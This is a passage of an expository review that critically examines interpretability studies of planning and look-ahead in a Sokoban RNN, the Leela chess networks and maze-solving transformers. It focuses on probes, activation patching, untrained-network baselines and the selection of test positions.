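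Taufeeque and colleagues wrote an automatic procedure to label channels so they could look for the same structures in the four other networks. On the original network, this procedure matched their manual labels for box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. All five networks had between 28 and 38 movement channels, and all had filters that extend routes in both directions. The inhibition between directions is less certain, because the researchers report the full pattern in "most" of the networks in the text but in all of them in a figure caption. They compared the channels and weights of the extra networks, but the published ablation and editing scores come from the original network.

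The study has no network that plays well without planning. Its closest substitute is a series of checkpoints, in which the inhibition between directions seems to appear suddenly, about 19 million steps into a run of two billion. The measure behind that result is

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" the average weight between different directions. It equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small they are. A jump from −1 to +1 can therefore come from two tiny weights changing sign. The weights themselves did keep growing afterwards, which is better evidence that the mechanism became important.

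### From "learned search" to "planning-like"

The June 2025 version of Taufeeque and colleagues' paper had the subtitle "finding a transition model and value function in an RNN that plays Sokoban". Its abstract compared the mechanisms to classic bidirectional search and described the channel activations as analogous to a value function, the part of a search program that scores positions or plans. The paper was published at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, with an abstract that does not use the terms "search" or "value function". The new abstract describes the filters as representing "part of" a learned transition model and the algorithm as "planning-like".

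The new wording fits the evidence better. The network treats each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board after a push, so its transition model is incomplete. The supposed value function also does not account for the length of a route, although every step reduces the agent's reward.

The stronger claim did not disappear, however. The first version had answered the question of whether mesa-optimizers exist "in the affirmative", for agents that act in an environment. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in their ICLR slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. The slides define search, or optimization, as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion, and credit the network with "sort of a value function". The claim depends on that criterion, and the head-start experiment suggests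 that the criterion is mostly which route connects first.

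## Look-ahead in a chess network, measured against an untrained copy

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela, a chess network about 85 times the size of FAR.AI's DRC(3,3). They also probed an untrained copy of it, a control that neither Sokoban team reported. They built comparisons into their interventions and used a weaker chess network to choose the test positions. They claim only that Leela looks ahead, and only in some positions.

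### Leela's inputs and training

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores many continuations before each move. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network processes the board once and outputs a probability for every legal move. A bot that plays this way on the chess site Lichess, using a slightly smaller version of the network, has reached ratings above 2600, far higher than those of most amateurs.

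Leela is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with the 64 squares of the board in place of words. It stores 768 numbers for each square and updates them in 15 layers. In each layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares. The score of a move depends only on the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The team guessed that Leela would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

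Leela was trained to reproduce in one pass what tree searches using an earlier network had found by exploring many lines, whereas DRC learned from reward alone. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore weaker evidence than look-ahead in DRC that ordinary training produces look-ahead, though Leela's network has no built-in search.

Leela's input also has some knowledge of chess built in. For every square, it lists the other squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. An untrained copy receives the same list, so it has information about how pieces move before any training.

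### Predicting the follow-up move

The test positions are Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The probe has to name h4, the "follow-up square", from Leela's activations on the starting position. It is told that the first move lands on g6, and it gives every square y a score:

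score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_g6)

h_y is the list of 768 numbers stored for square y. U and V are learned tables of weights that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers, and the score measures how well the two shortened lists match. The probe outputs the square with the highest score. An attention head uses almost the same formula to compute how much one square should draw on another. The team chose this formula because they had found a head that often linked these two squares.

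They fitted a separate probe after each layer, using 70% of the puzzles for training and 30% for testing. Accuracy peaked at 92% (±1) after layer 12, while probes on a randomly initialized copy of Leela reached only 15% (±2). The abstract describes this as predicting the move, but the figures cover only the square the piece lands on. A second probe predicts which square the piece comes from, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy separately.

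Random guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so the probe on the untrained copy was almost ten times as accurate as chance. Random weights scramble the information about the board but don't erase it, so the probe can still learn regularities from it. For example, follow-up moves might often land near the enemy king. The probe also receives the landing square of the correct first move, a strong hint that the untrained copy could not have supplied. The probe therefore gets about 13 of the 90 percentage points between guessing and 92% without any training of the network.

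The remaining 77 points come from training. The error margins reflect both the variation between five fits of the probe and the limited number of test puzzles. If all five fits used the same untrained copy, as the description suggests, the ±2 does not cover differences between random copies, but these hardly matter with a gap this wide.

### Where the baseline came from

Researchers who study language developed the untrained-copy baseline. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, credit Conneau and colleagues with using it earlier. Conneau's team had found that untrained recurrent networks beat many trained ones at some tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contains.

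Zhang and Bowman probed recurrent networks for the grammatical role of each word. With all the probe data, an untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one at labelling parts of speech, and within 8 points on a more detailed set of labels. When they cut the probe data to 1%, the untrained network fell below every trained network and below a lookup table that gives each word its most common label. They suspected that the probes had been memorizing combinations of neighbouring words, which random weights preserve. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained network beat every trained one.

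This matters for Leela because its probe had little data, with about 15,750 training puzzles for the roughly 49,000 weights in U and V. A probe may need many more examples to extract information from an untrained copy than from a trained network, so the 15% may partly reflect the size of the dataset. Jenner and colleagues found that the probe's settings, including its size, hardly affected its accuracy, but they don't report how accuracy changed with the number of puzzles. More data could narrow the 77-point gap but probably wouldn't close it.

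In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) presented their random-label tasks as a complement to random-network baselines. They fitted several kinds of probe to ELMo, a language model, and the table gives the percentage of answers the probes got right.

| Probe and task | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, parts of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
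| One hidden layer, parts of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear, links between words | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can memorize nearly anything. The probe that Jenner and colleagues used on Leela is bilinear, like the one in the last row. They cite this paper for the probe's form but did not run a control task.

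A control task could assign a fixed random "follow-up square" to each square on which the first move can land, but it would probably add little. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task measures only memorization. The greater worry with Leela is that the probe itself computes a plausible follow-up from the position of the pieces, and the untrained copy tests for that more directly.

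### Tools that give answers about random networks

The same comparison can test a method of explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of an image on which a network's decision supposedly depends. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the highlighting changed. The highlighting from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed, and it resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Two simpler methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

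The outcome also depends on the examples. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and Guided Backpropagation also passed on these images. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

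*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a recent paper, found the problem in newer methods by comparing a trained language model, BERT, with 100 randomized copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The paper points out that the other layers can still contain grammatical information. Much of it is already present in the input and survives random layers, so the useful quantity is how much the trained model adds.

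Many researchers now study language models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large list of "features", which people or other models then try to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained and randomized models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each feature by whether a written description of it predicted where it would be active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and randomized models, especially among the larger ones. However, features in later layers of the trained models responded to more varied words, while those in the randomized models stayed tied to one or a few.

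In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but froze part of the autoencoder at random values. The frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. Intervening on a network therefore doesn't by itself guard against misleading results, because a partly random tool can do as well as a trained one on a standard editing test.

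Leela's probe passed a comparison with an untrained network, the kind of test that these methods failed. Chess may make such a test easier to pass, since Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

### Trained networks that do not look ahead

Comparing Leela with an untrained copy can't show whether a trained network that plays by heuristics would also pass the probing test. If Leela had learned to associate certain patterns of pieces with a first move and a follow-up, a probe could read the follow-up even if the network never worked out what happens after the first move.

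Jenner and colleagues filtered their puzzles with Little Demon 2, a chess network with only 390,000 parameters, but they don't report probing it. Probing it as a control would test whether the follow-up can be read from any trained chess network. A fair comparison would use puzzles that both networks solve. The filtered puzzles are unsuitable because the team kept only those where the small network gives low probability to the player's moves, so a poor probe result on them would be partly due to the selection. If the probe did nearly as well on the small network, the 92% would be weak evidence of look-ahead, unless the small network also looks ahead.

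*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons that are easy to run, such as randomizing only some of a network's blocks. When the paper kept a language model's word embeddings and randomized everything after them, probes could still predict the locations of named places fairly well, which showed that much of the "map" was in the embeddings. Randomizing only Leela's layers 8 to 12 would show whether the follow-up square becomes readable in those layers or earlier. Probing a partly trained checkpoint would show whether look-ahead appears with playing strength or after it, though this test would have the same problem as the Sokoban checkpoints.

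### Patching the follow-up square

An untrained copy can't serve as a control for interventions because it has no preference for the right move that an edit could weaken. The comparisons have to come from within the trained network.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this makes Leela much less likely to choose the right move, the choice depended on information in those activations. They measured the change in the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.

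The researchers needed alterations that a network could detect by looking ahead but would miss using simple heuristics. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% while barely changing the small network's preference for that move. They then picked the one that changed the small network's output least.

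In layer 10, patching the follow-up square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding the follow-up square, the altered square and the first move's landing square. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. Picking the largest effect in each puzzle raises this average, but the follow-up square's average effect was still more than three times as large.

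The size of the whole alteration gives another reference point. Every puzzle starts with Leela giving the right move at least 50%, and every alteration brings it below 10%, so the full change in log odds is always more than

ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.1/0.9) = 2.2

A single square in a single layer therefore accounts for a considerable part of the full change, though the published figures don't include the average full change.

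The most important square also changes across the layers. In early layers it is the altered square, the only place where the two inputs differ. In middle layers it is the follow-up square, and in the last layers it is the square where the first move lands. A network that used the follow-up move to choose the first move would show this order.

Heuristics could explain part of the result. In a knight fork, the follow-up captures one of the two attacked pieces, so the follow-up square is where that piece stands now. If the alteration adds a pawn that defends the piece, a network might well record on the piece's square that it is defended, which is a fact about the current board. Patching that square would then spoil the choice of move even if the network did not look ahead. Sorting the puzzles by whether the follow-up is a capture would help to test this, since the explanation works much less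 well when the follow-up lands on an empty square, as the rook seems to in the example above.

The squares of the opponent's reply are also not especially important to Leela, although look-ahead along a line of moves would suggest they are. The team is unsure why, but suggests that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

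### Cutting attention between squares

To find how information gets from the follow-up square to the first move, the team patched each of the 360 attention heads in turn. One head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Each head has 4,096 entries, one for every pair of squares, and each entry sets how strongly one square draws on the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one carrying information from the follow-up square to the landing square of the first move. If the largest entry fell on a random pair, this would happen in 0.02% of puzzles.

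Setting that single entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in just over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. This comparison is less strict than it looks, because most of those entries send information to squares that play no direct part in the first move. Only 63 of them feed the same landing square, and another 64 feed the square the piece leaves. Few layers follow L12H12, so information sent elsewhere has little chance to affect the output. Removing the strongest of the 63 other entries that feed the landing square would be a closer control.

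The result also applies to only a minority of puzzles. In almost 90% of all the puzzles, removing the entry lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can be only one of the ways future moves influence the present one.

Another experiment tested whether Leela computes what the follow-up would achieve. The team inspected attention patterns by hand and identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. When the follow-up was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the follow-up square. They left one connection intact, to the square the rook would come from, so that the network could still represent the move but not what a rook on h4 would attack.

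The cut lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Two other cuts, one at the same square in the heads for other pieces and one at a random square, had little effect. This rules out general damage from cutting attention as the explanation, because the effect depended on both the square and the kind of head.

| Change to the network | Effect on the log odds of the right move | Comparison | Effect of the comparison |
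|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the follow-up square in layer 10 | down 1.88 on average | most damaging other square | down 0.55 on average |
| Remove one entry of L12H12 | down more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | remove the other 4,095 entries | much smaller |
| Cut heads for the follow-up piece at the follow-up square | down at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | heads for other pieces, or a random square | little |

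The piece-head experiment is the best evidence of look-ahead in the paper, because a heuristic about the current board has little use for the squares a rook would attack from a square it has not yet reached. But a random square is an easy comparison, since most squares on a chessboard don't matter to a given tactic. Another square to which the same rook could legally move would be harder to beat. It would also test whether Leela compares several follow-ups, because cutting attention there should matter if it does.

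The published conference version repeats the interventions using Leela's estimate of its winning chances instead of its choice of move. The results are similar. L12H12 is again important, and another head, L14H3, also matters a great deal. Both outputs rely on the same 15 layers, so this is a useful check on the measurement but doesn't test a second network.

### How a weaker network shaped the test positions

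The team did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Since they wanted positions where heuristics were likely to fail, they started from 900,000 puzzles and applied three filters. They removed a puzzle if

- Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% to any of the player's moves in the best line,
- Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves, or
- Little Demon 2 gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply.

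About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. The team set the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles by hand and did not tune them on the experimental results, which removes one way the selection could have produced the findings.

A weaker network has advantages over Lichess's human difficulty ratings as a filter. It removes puzzles that are easy for networks rather than for people, and it works in domains without human ratings. But it rules out only heuristics that fit into 390,000 parameters. Leela has about 280 times as many, so it may still solve the remaining puzzles with a larger set of learned patterns.

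The filter also affects how to interpret the untrained baseline. The small network tends to solve puzzles with an easily guessed follow-up, such as an obvious recapture, so few of them remain. On ordinary puzzles, the untrained copy might score well above 15%.

The puzzles that Leela fails are removed because all the methods look for one specific future line. When Leela solves a puzzle, that line is the correct one, but when it fails, it could be representing any of many wrong lines. The 92% therefore applies only to positions where Leela goes on to play the right moves. In a position where Leela represented the wrong follow-up, the probe would be marked wrong even if Leela was looking ahead. The requirement that the reply be obvious also raises the score, because nobody can predict a follow-up that depends on an unpredictable reply.

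The team reported that the selection favored puzzles in which the first move and the reply land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. These puzzles make up 47% of the original collection and 83% of the selected set. Same-square puzzles were therefore more than five times as likely as the others to survive the filters (about 4.4% against 0.8%). Jenner and colleagues suggest that this happened because sacrifices are hard for the small network. The filter for obvious replies probably also contributed, since capturing an offered piece is often the obvious reply.

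The team split the puzzles by whether the two squares differ and repeated the experiments. Where they differ, the effects were generally much weaker. Most kept the same pattern, but the L12H12 result reversed, with removal of the other 4,095 entries doing more harm than removal of the single entry. The head may have a different function in those puzzles, or it may handle something specific to sacrifices.

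The overall averages therefore depend on the mix of puzzles. Suppose that patching the follow-up square has half the effect when the squares differ. An average of 1.88 then implies an effect of 2.05 on same-square puzzles and 1.03 on the others, and with the original mix the average would be

0.47 × 2.05 + 0.53 × 1.03 = 1.51

The effect would still be large, but taking 1.88 as typical of chess puzzles would overstate it. The selected positions are also unusual in other ways that reweighting could not correct.

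### One line of play

All these tests follow only the correct line, so they don't test for search, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments could all have given the same results if a pattern had led the network to represent the winning continuation and use it to support the first move, without considering any other line. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* later examined alternative lines.

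The team names three further limits. They can't describe the algorithm that Leela uses, they don't know how look-ahead combines with heuristics in ordinary positions, and chess may favour look-ahead more than most domains do. The preprint called the findings "an existence proof", and the conference version calls them "clear evidence". The preprint's wording fits the scope better because the experiments examined only one trained network.

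## What later chess studies confirmed and left untested

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in one trained network, as far as the player's second move. In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz asked how much further ahead Leela looks and whether it represents more than one line. Other researchers then examined Leela's choice of move layer by layer, analyzed the inner workings of a larger Leela network, and studied a network that imitates human players. None of these researchers repeated the 2024 tests on a separately trained network.

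### Looking further ahead

Cruz counted the moves of both sides, as the 2024 paper did, so the third, fifth and seventh moves all belong to the player who starts. Cruz reused the 2024 puzzles for the third and fifth moves. Seven-move puzzles are scarcer, so Cruz loosened the filter for them and collected about 2,200.

Cruz then sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because the 2024 results had differed between such groups. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, and the third move lands elsewhere. In a "122" puzzle, the player's second move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. In a "123" puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

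Patching the fifth-move square lowered the log odds of the right first move in most groups of five-move puzzles. The effect was strongest in group 11223 and almost absent in 11233. Cruz proposes that Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly, and that the size of the effect depends on the pattern of the latest three moves. A follow-up matters most after an opponent's capture, as in 112, and least when it is a recapture, as in 122. This order held for the third and fifth moves but only partly for the seventh. Cruz drew the hypothesis from the same plots that support it, so it still needs to be tested on new puzzles.

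According to the abstract, Leela processes information "up to seven moves ahead", but the evidence at that distance is weak. Patching the seventh-move square had a small effect, and the probe for that square was only slightly more accurate than the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

### What the second analysis reproduced

Later work confirmed several of the 2024 findings. The squares where pieces land mattered, but the squares they leave did not. Attention head L12H12 again carried information from the follow-up square to the first move's landing square, and in some groups also from the fifth-move square. The role of the opponent's moves remained unclear. Probes could read these moves from the activations, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect in any group where those squares were distinct from the player's.

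The study also narrowed the finding about L12H12, the head that supplied the 2024 paper's clearest example of information moving "backward in time". L12H12 mattered most in the 112 group of puzzles, and within that group it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In the 122 and 123 groups, patching any single head had little effect. Another head, L12H17, was more important in longer puzzles without a checkmate. L12H12 therefore matters mainly in one kind of position, which the puzzle filter had made very common.

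Cruz analysed the weights that Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned to work from the current position alone, and based the code heavily on theirs. For the filter used to select the puzzles the two papers share, Cruz gives limits of 5% for the right first move and 70% for the reply, while Jenner and colleagues' 2024 paper gives 10% and 50%, so at least one description is probably wrong.

This second analysis showed how the results vary across positions, but the results could still reflect an error in the shared code or a quirk of that one training run. As before, only one trained network was known to pass the tests.

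### Two lines at once

Search requires more than one candidate, so Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Leela also had to give at least 70% to the reply and the follow-up in each line. One of the two lines had to be the winning one, which could not end in checkmate, and the first moves and follow-ups had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of 4,062,423 puzzles qualified. The published patching plots show four groups of them, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

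Patching the square of either line's follow-up move often made the other line's first move more likely. Cruz concludes that Leela considers alternative lines.

Some of this effect is arithmetic, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Suppose that A and B have 45% each, and that patching lowers only B's raw score, the number from which the network computes its probability, by 1. The combined weight of all moves other than A then falls from 0.55 to 0.266, and A's log odds rise by

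ln(0.55 / 0.266) = 0.73

although the patch changed nothing about A. A rise in A's odds therefore doesn't show that the network weighed the two lines against each other at an earlier stage.

The result still goes beyond the 2024 evidence. Move B's follow-up square affects B's chances of being chosen in a position where move A is about equally attractive, so Leela seems to represent follow-ups to two different first moves. The output then compares the two moves' scores. If each score reflected how well its line turns out, this would be a shallow form of search even on FAR.AI's strict definition. To test this, one could alter a position so that B's follow-up wins a pawn instead of a rook, and check whether B's raw score falls while A's stays the same.

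Cruz acknowledges that the study can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. One position can match two learned patterns that each span several moves.

### Right answers that Leela does not play

The 2024 study left out puzzles that Leela fails. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied some of them in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the original Leela network, which also takes the seven preceding positions as input, so their results don't depend on the 2024 study's fine-tuning. The original and fine-tuned networks come from the same training run.

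The team switched off every layer after a chosen one and had the output stage pick a move from that layer's output, a technique called the logit lens. In a tournament between the resulting players, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to about 1,000 in the middle layers and 2,268 for the full network. The team calls a puzzle "forgotten" if the right move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. An adapted version of the 2024 filter selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves.

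All three of the 2024 tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained copy of the network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the drop is probably due to the positions themselves. Removing the single L12H12 entry that links the two squares again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

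On forgotten puzzles, Leela plays a different first move from the correct one, but a probe can still read the follow-up to the correct move. This removes one alternative explanation for the 92% in the 2024 paper, that the probe might succeed by reading a decision the network has already made. That was possible on solved puzzles, where the follow-up belongs to the line Leela goes on to play.

The forgotten puzzles are not a negative control, however, because the team chose puzzles for which some layer had ranked the right move first. The right move is a capture in 77.9% of them and a check in 76.9%, and an early layer may favour such moves for simple reasons. But Sandmann and colleagues found that 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved after the last attention step, just before the network's final computation. A harder comparison would use puzzles that no layer solves. If probes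 could read the follow-up equally well there, their accuracy would be weak evidence that Leela had worked out the line.

The team attributes the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play, which grows in the late layers. Pushing the activations against that preference recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than random pushes of the same size did. But on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, 519 in all. Leela originally failed about 1,140 of the 10,000, so the 519 included roughly 280 forgotten puzzles and 240 that no layer had solved. Since nearly half of the gain came from the second group, the edit probably works partly by favouring the aggressive moves that puzzles reward.

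In these puzzles, the future line makes the right move more probable but doesn't determine which move Leela chooses. A probe or patching result alone can't show how often look-ahead determines Leela's move.

### Other chess networks

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a Leela network that stores 1,024 numbers per square instead of 768. They replaced its layers with approximations built from many rarely active features, then removed features one at a time to see which ones supported a move. Their look-ahead example is a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by checkmate with a rook on h4, apparently the same puzzle the 2024 paper used as an illustration. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a later feature carried that information back to g6. This matches the 2024 result with a different network and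 method, but on one position that was already known to be a good example.

The team also found that the 100 most influential features for BT4's two top-ranked moves overlapped by only 7% on average, and described this as parallel reasoning. Because a move's score depends only on its start and end squares, moves between different squares could have separate features whether or not the network looks ahead.

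BT4's results on checkmate puzzles suggest that look-ahead is only part of its strength. Its accuracy was 99.6% on mates in one and 97.0% on mates in two, but 70.7% on mates in five. Counting both sides' moves, a mate in five ends on the ninth move, and Cruz found little sign that the smaller Leela represents even the seventh. If BT4's limit is similar, it often starts a winning line without representing the checkmate at the end.

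*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players. Maia-3 takes a skill rating as an input, so its play can be weakened without changing its weights. Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads one at a time, measured how much the raw score of a move changed, and computed the average layer at which the heads mattered. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved that average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and about 0.5 layers deeper for forks by other pieces. The average also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders.

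Longer checkmates did not shift more than short ones, as they might have if stronger play mainly meant looking further ahead and looking further needed deeper layers. After subtracting the shift for the best other move, the shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. For sacrifices, this difference was indistinguishable from zero. These results are weak evidence about look-ahead, because Litman didn't test whether Maia-3 represents future moves, and a network can look further without using later layers.

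The table compares the controls in the four studies.

| Study | Network | Untrained copy | Weaker network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | Leela, fine-tuned | yes, for probes | to choose puzzles and altered positions | none |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Leela, original weights | yes, for probes | to choose puzzles and altered positions | four more Leela networks, for the layer readings only |
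| Lin and colleagues | Leela BT4 | not in the main analysis | not in the main analysis | none |
| Litman | Maia-3 | no | the same weights at a lower skill setting | initial results on two other sizes |

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in all the Leela networks they examined, but ran the look-ahead tests on only one. None of the four studies tested a very different architecture, since Leela and Maia-3 are both transformers that give each square its own position in the input. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that learned preferences may also override correct solutions in transformers trained on the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, but they did not test this.

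### The missing replication

A proper replication would run the 2024 tests on several chess networks trained from different random starts. Five networks of the same design would be a reasonable minimum, since all five passing would support the claim that look-ahead appears in more than half of such runs. Testing one or two networks of another kind, such as Maia-3, would show whether the result depends on training from Leela's own searches.

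The study would also need a small network that researchers expect to fail the tests. Little Demon 2 is one candidate, but a two-layer transformer trained on the same games would be better. The tests could run on it unchanged, and it would have very few steps to work out a follow-up move and pass the result back.

Repeating the 2024 analysis on another network would require rules for choosing attention heads, because the head numbered L12H12 there will probably do something else. Researchers could pick the most important head on half of the puzzles and test it on the other half. Jenner and colleagues identified by eye the heads that follow knight, bishop and rook moves, so researchers would also need a numerical criterion for finding those.

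Cruz ran every experiment in two days on one consumer graphics card, and the Leela project publishes many trained networks on which the analysis could be repeated. These networks may have learned from overlapping sets of games, though, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among networks trained from scratch on separate games.

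## Maze studies: representing the maze and planning through it

Repeating a maze study would take much less compute than repeating a chess study. A maze network trains in a few hours on one graphics card, and a short program can check every answer. The textbook methods for solving mazes also fail in known ways, so researchers can compare a network's mistakes with those of a particular method. One team made this comparison for a network that had supposedly learned a general maze-solving algorithm.

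A maze solver needs a map, meaning a record of which neighbouring cells are open to each other, and a route, meaning the moves that lead to the exit. The network's input already contains the map, but the network has to work out the route. Decoding the map from the network therefore does not show that it planned a route, because a network that always stepped to the open cell nearest the exit would also need the map but would not plan.

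### Walls decoded from a single token

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, then the start, the target and the shortest path, one cell per token. To look for an internal map of the maze, the team trained linear probes on the activations at the marker just before the path. Each probe predicted whether there was a wall on one side of one cell. In their main network, "jirpy", the probes were over 90% accurate at the second layer, and the team could redraw whole mazes from the probes' output.

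The baseline for this score is well above zero, partly because the outer walls never change. In a 6×6 maze with no loops and no sealed-off cells, 35 of the 60 boundaries between cells are open. A probe that always outputs "wall" on the outer edge and "open" everywhere else is right about

(24 + 70) / 144 = 65%

of the 144 cell sides. The team does not report probing an untrained copy, the control that Jenner and colleagues used for Leela. The text names each cell once for every connection it has. Even a network with random weights that blurred all the tokens together would therefore preserve how many open sides each cell has, and a linear probe could probably use that to beat 65%.

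Jirpy's behaviour shows that a network can have a map of a maze without reliably finding a valid route through it. On 6×6 mazes, it reached the target 99.2% of the time but stayed within the walls only 84.0% of the time. On 7×7 mazes, which were larger than the dense mazes it had trained on, it reached the target in 98.4% and stayed within the walls in 29.7%. It therefore reached the target by passing through a wall in at least two thirds of these larger mazes. Separate probe scores for those mazes would help show whether the network lost the map or failed to use it, but the team doesn't report them.

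The abstract also mentions representations of "valid paths", but the evidence for them concerns only the next step. One attention head draws mostly on cells one step from the current position, and the later layers favour neighbouring cells that are not behind a wall. The team did not train probes to predict the rest of the route.

### The best network of a sweep

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained many networks with different settings and chose jirpy because it solved complex mazes best. It also had the most accurate probes. Choosing the best network can hide how rare such maps are. Suppose that only one training run in ten produces a readable map. A sweep of 20 runs would still contain at least one such network with probability

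1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

and if good solvers tend to have maps, the network chosen for its solving would probably be one of them.

The very best solvers in the sweep all had a clear map, but the probes found none in some other networks that also solved mazes well. Probe accuracy on poor solvers never exceeded 80%. These weaker networks are an informal control, and their results suggest comparing the 90% with a baseline well above the 65% from a fixed guess. The abstract's claim of "consistent emergence" of maze representations is too strong for these results, which support the narrower claim that the best solvers in one sweep had a map that a linear probe could read.

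The team closely examined one other network, "hallway", which had trained only on mazes without forks. Probes found no clear map in it. This doesn't show that a network builds a map only when it has to choose between paths, because hallway was also about an eighth of jirpy's size and learned from the whole text, while jirpy learned only from the path. Any of these differences could explain the result.

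The team also probed checkpoints and found that jirpy's map became readable fastest when its solving improved fastest. They call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the network uses the map. Comparing the timing of the jumps is better than comparing two rising curves, but one training run gives very few jumps to compare.

### Two networks that store the map differently

Researchers have to edit a network's map to find out whether the network uses it. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few "features". For each of two methods of encoding token position, they chose the best transformer from a new sweep. "Stan" learned a separate set of numbers for each position and solved 96.6% of mazes. "Terry" used rotary encoding, which builds relative position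 into the attention calculation, and solved 94.3%.

In both networks, the first layer gathers information about each connection's two cells at the semicolon that follows them. The team trained decision trees to predict from the features whether a given connection was present. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan combined a general semicolon feature with one for the particular connection. The team thinks edits with linear probes failed in earlier work because a single probe direction would also disturb the general feature.

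Terry stores each maze connection as a single feature, while Stan uses a two-part code. If the team had studied only Terry, they could easily have reported that maze transformers in general use single features. They found the same two-part code when they fitted a second autoencoder to Stan, so it isn't an accident of the first autoencoder, though it could still be an accident of Stan's training run. The team suggests that the position encoding causes the difference between the networks. With only one network per encoding, the difference could equally come from chance or from the number of attention heads (eight in Stan and four in Terry). Training several networks with each encoding would separate these explanations.

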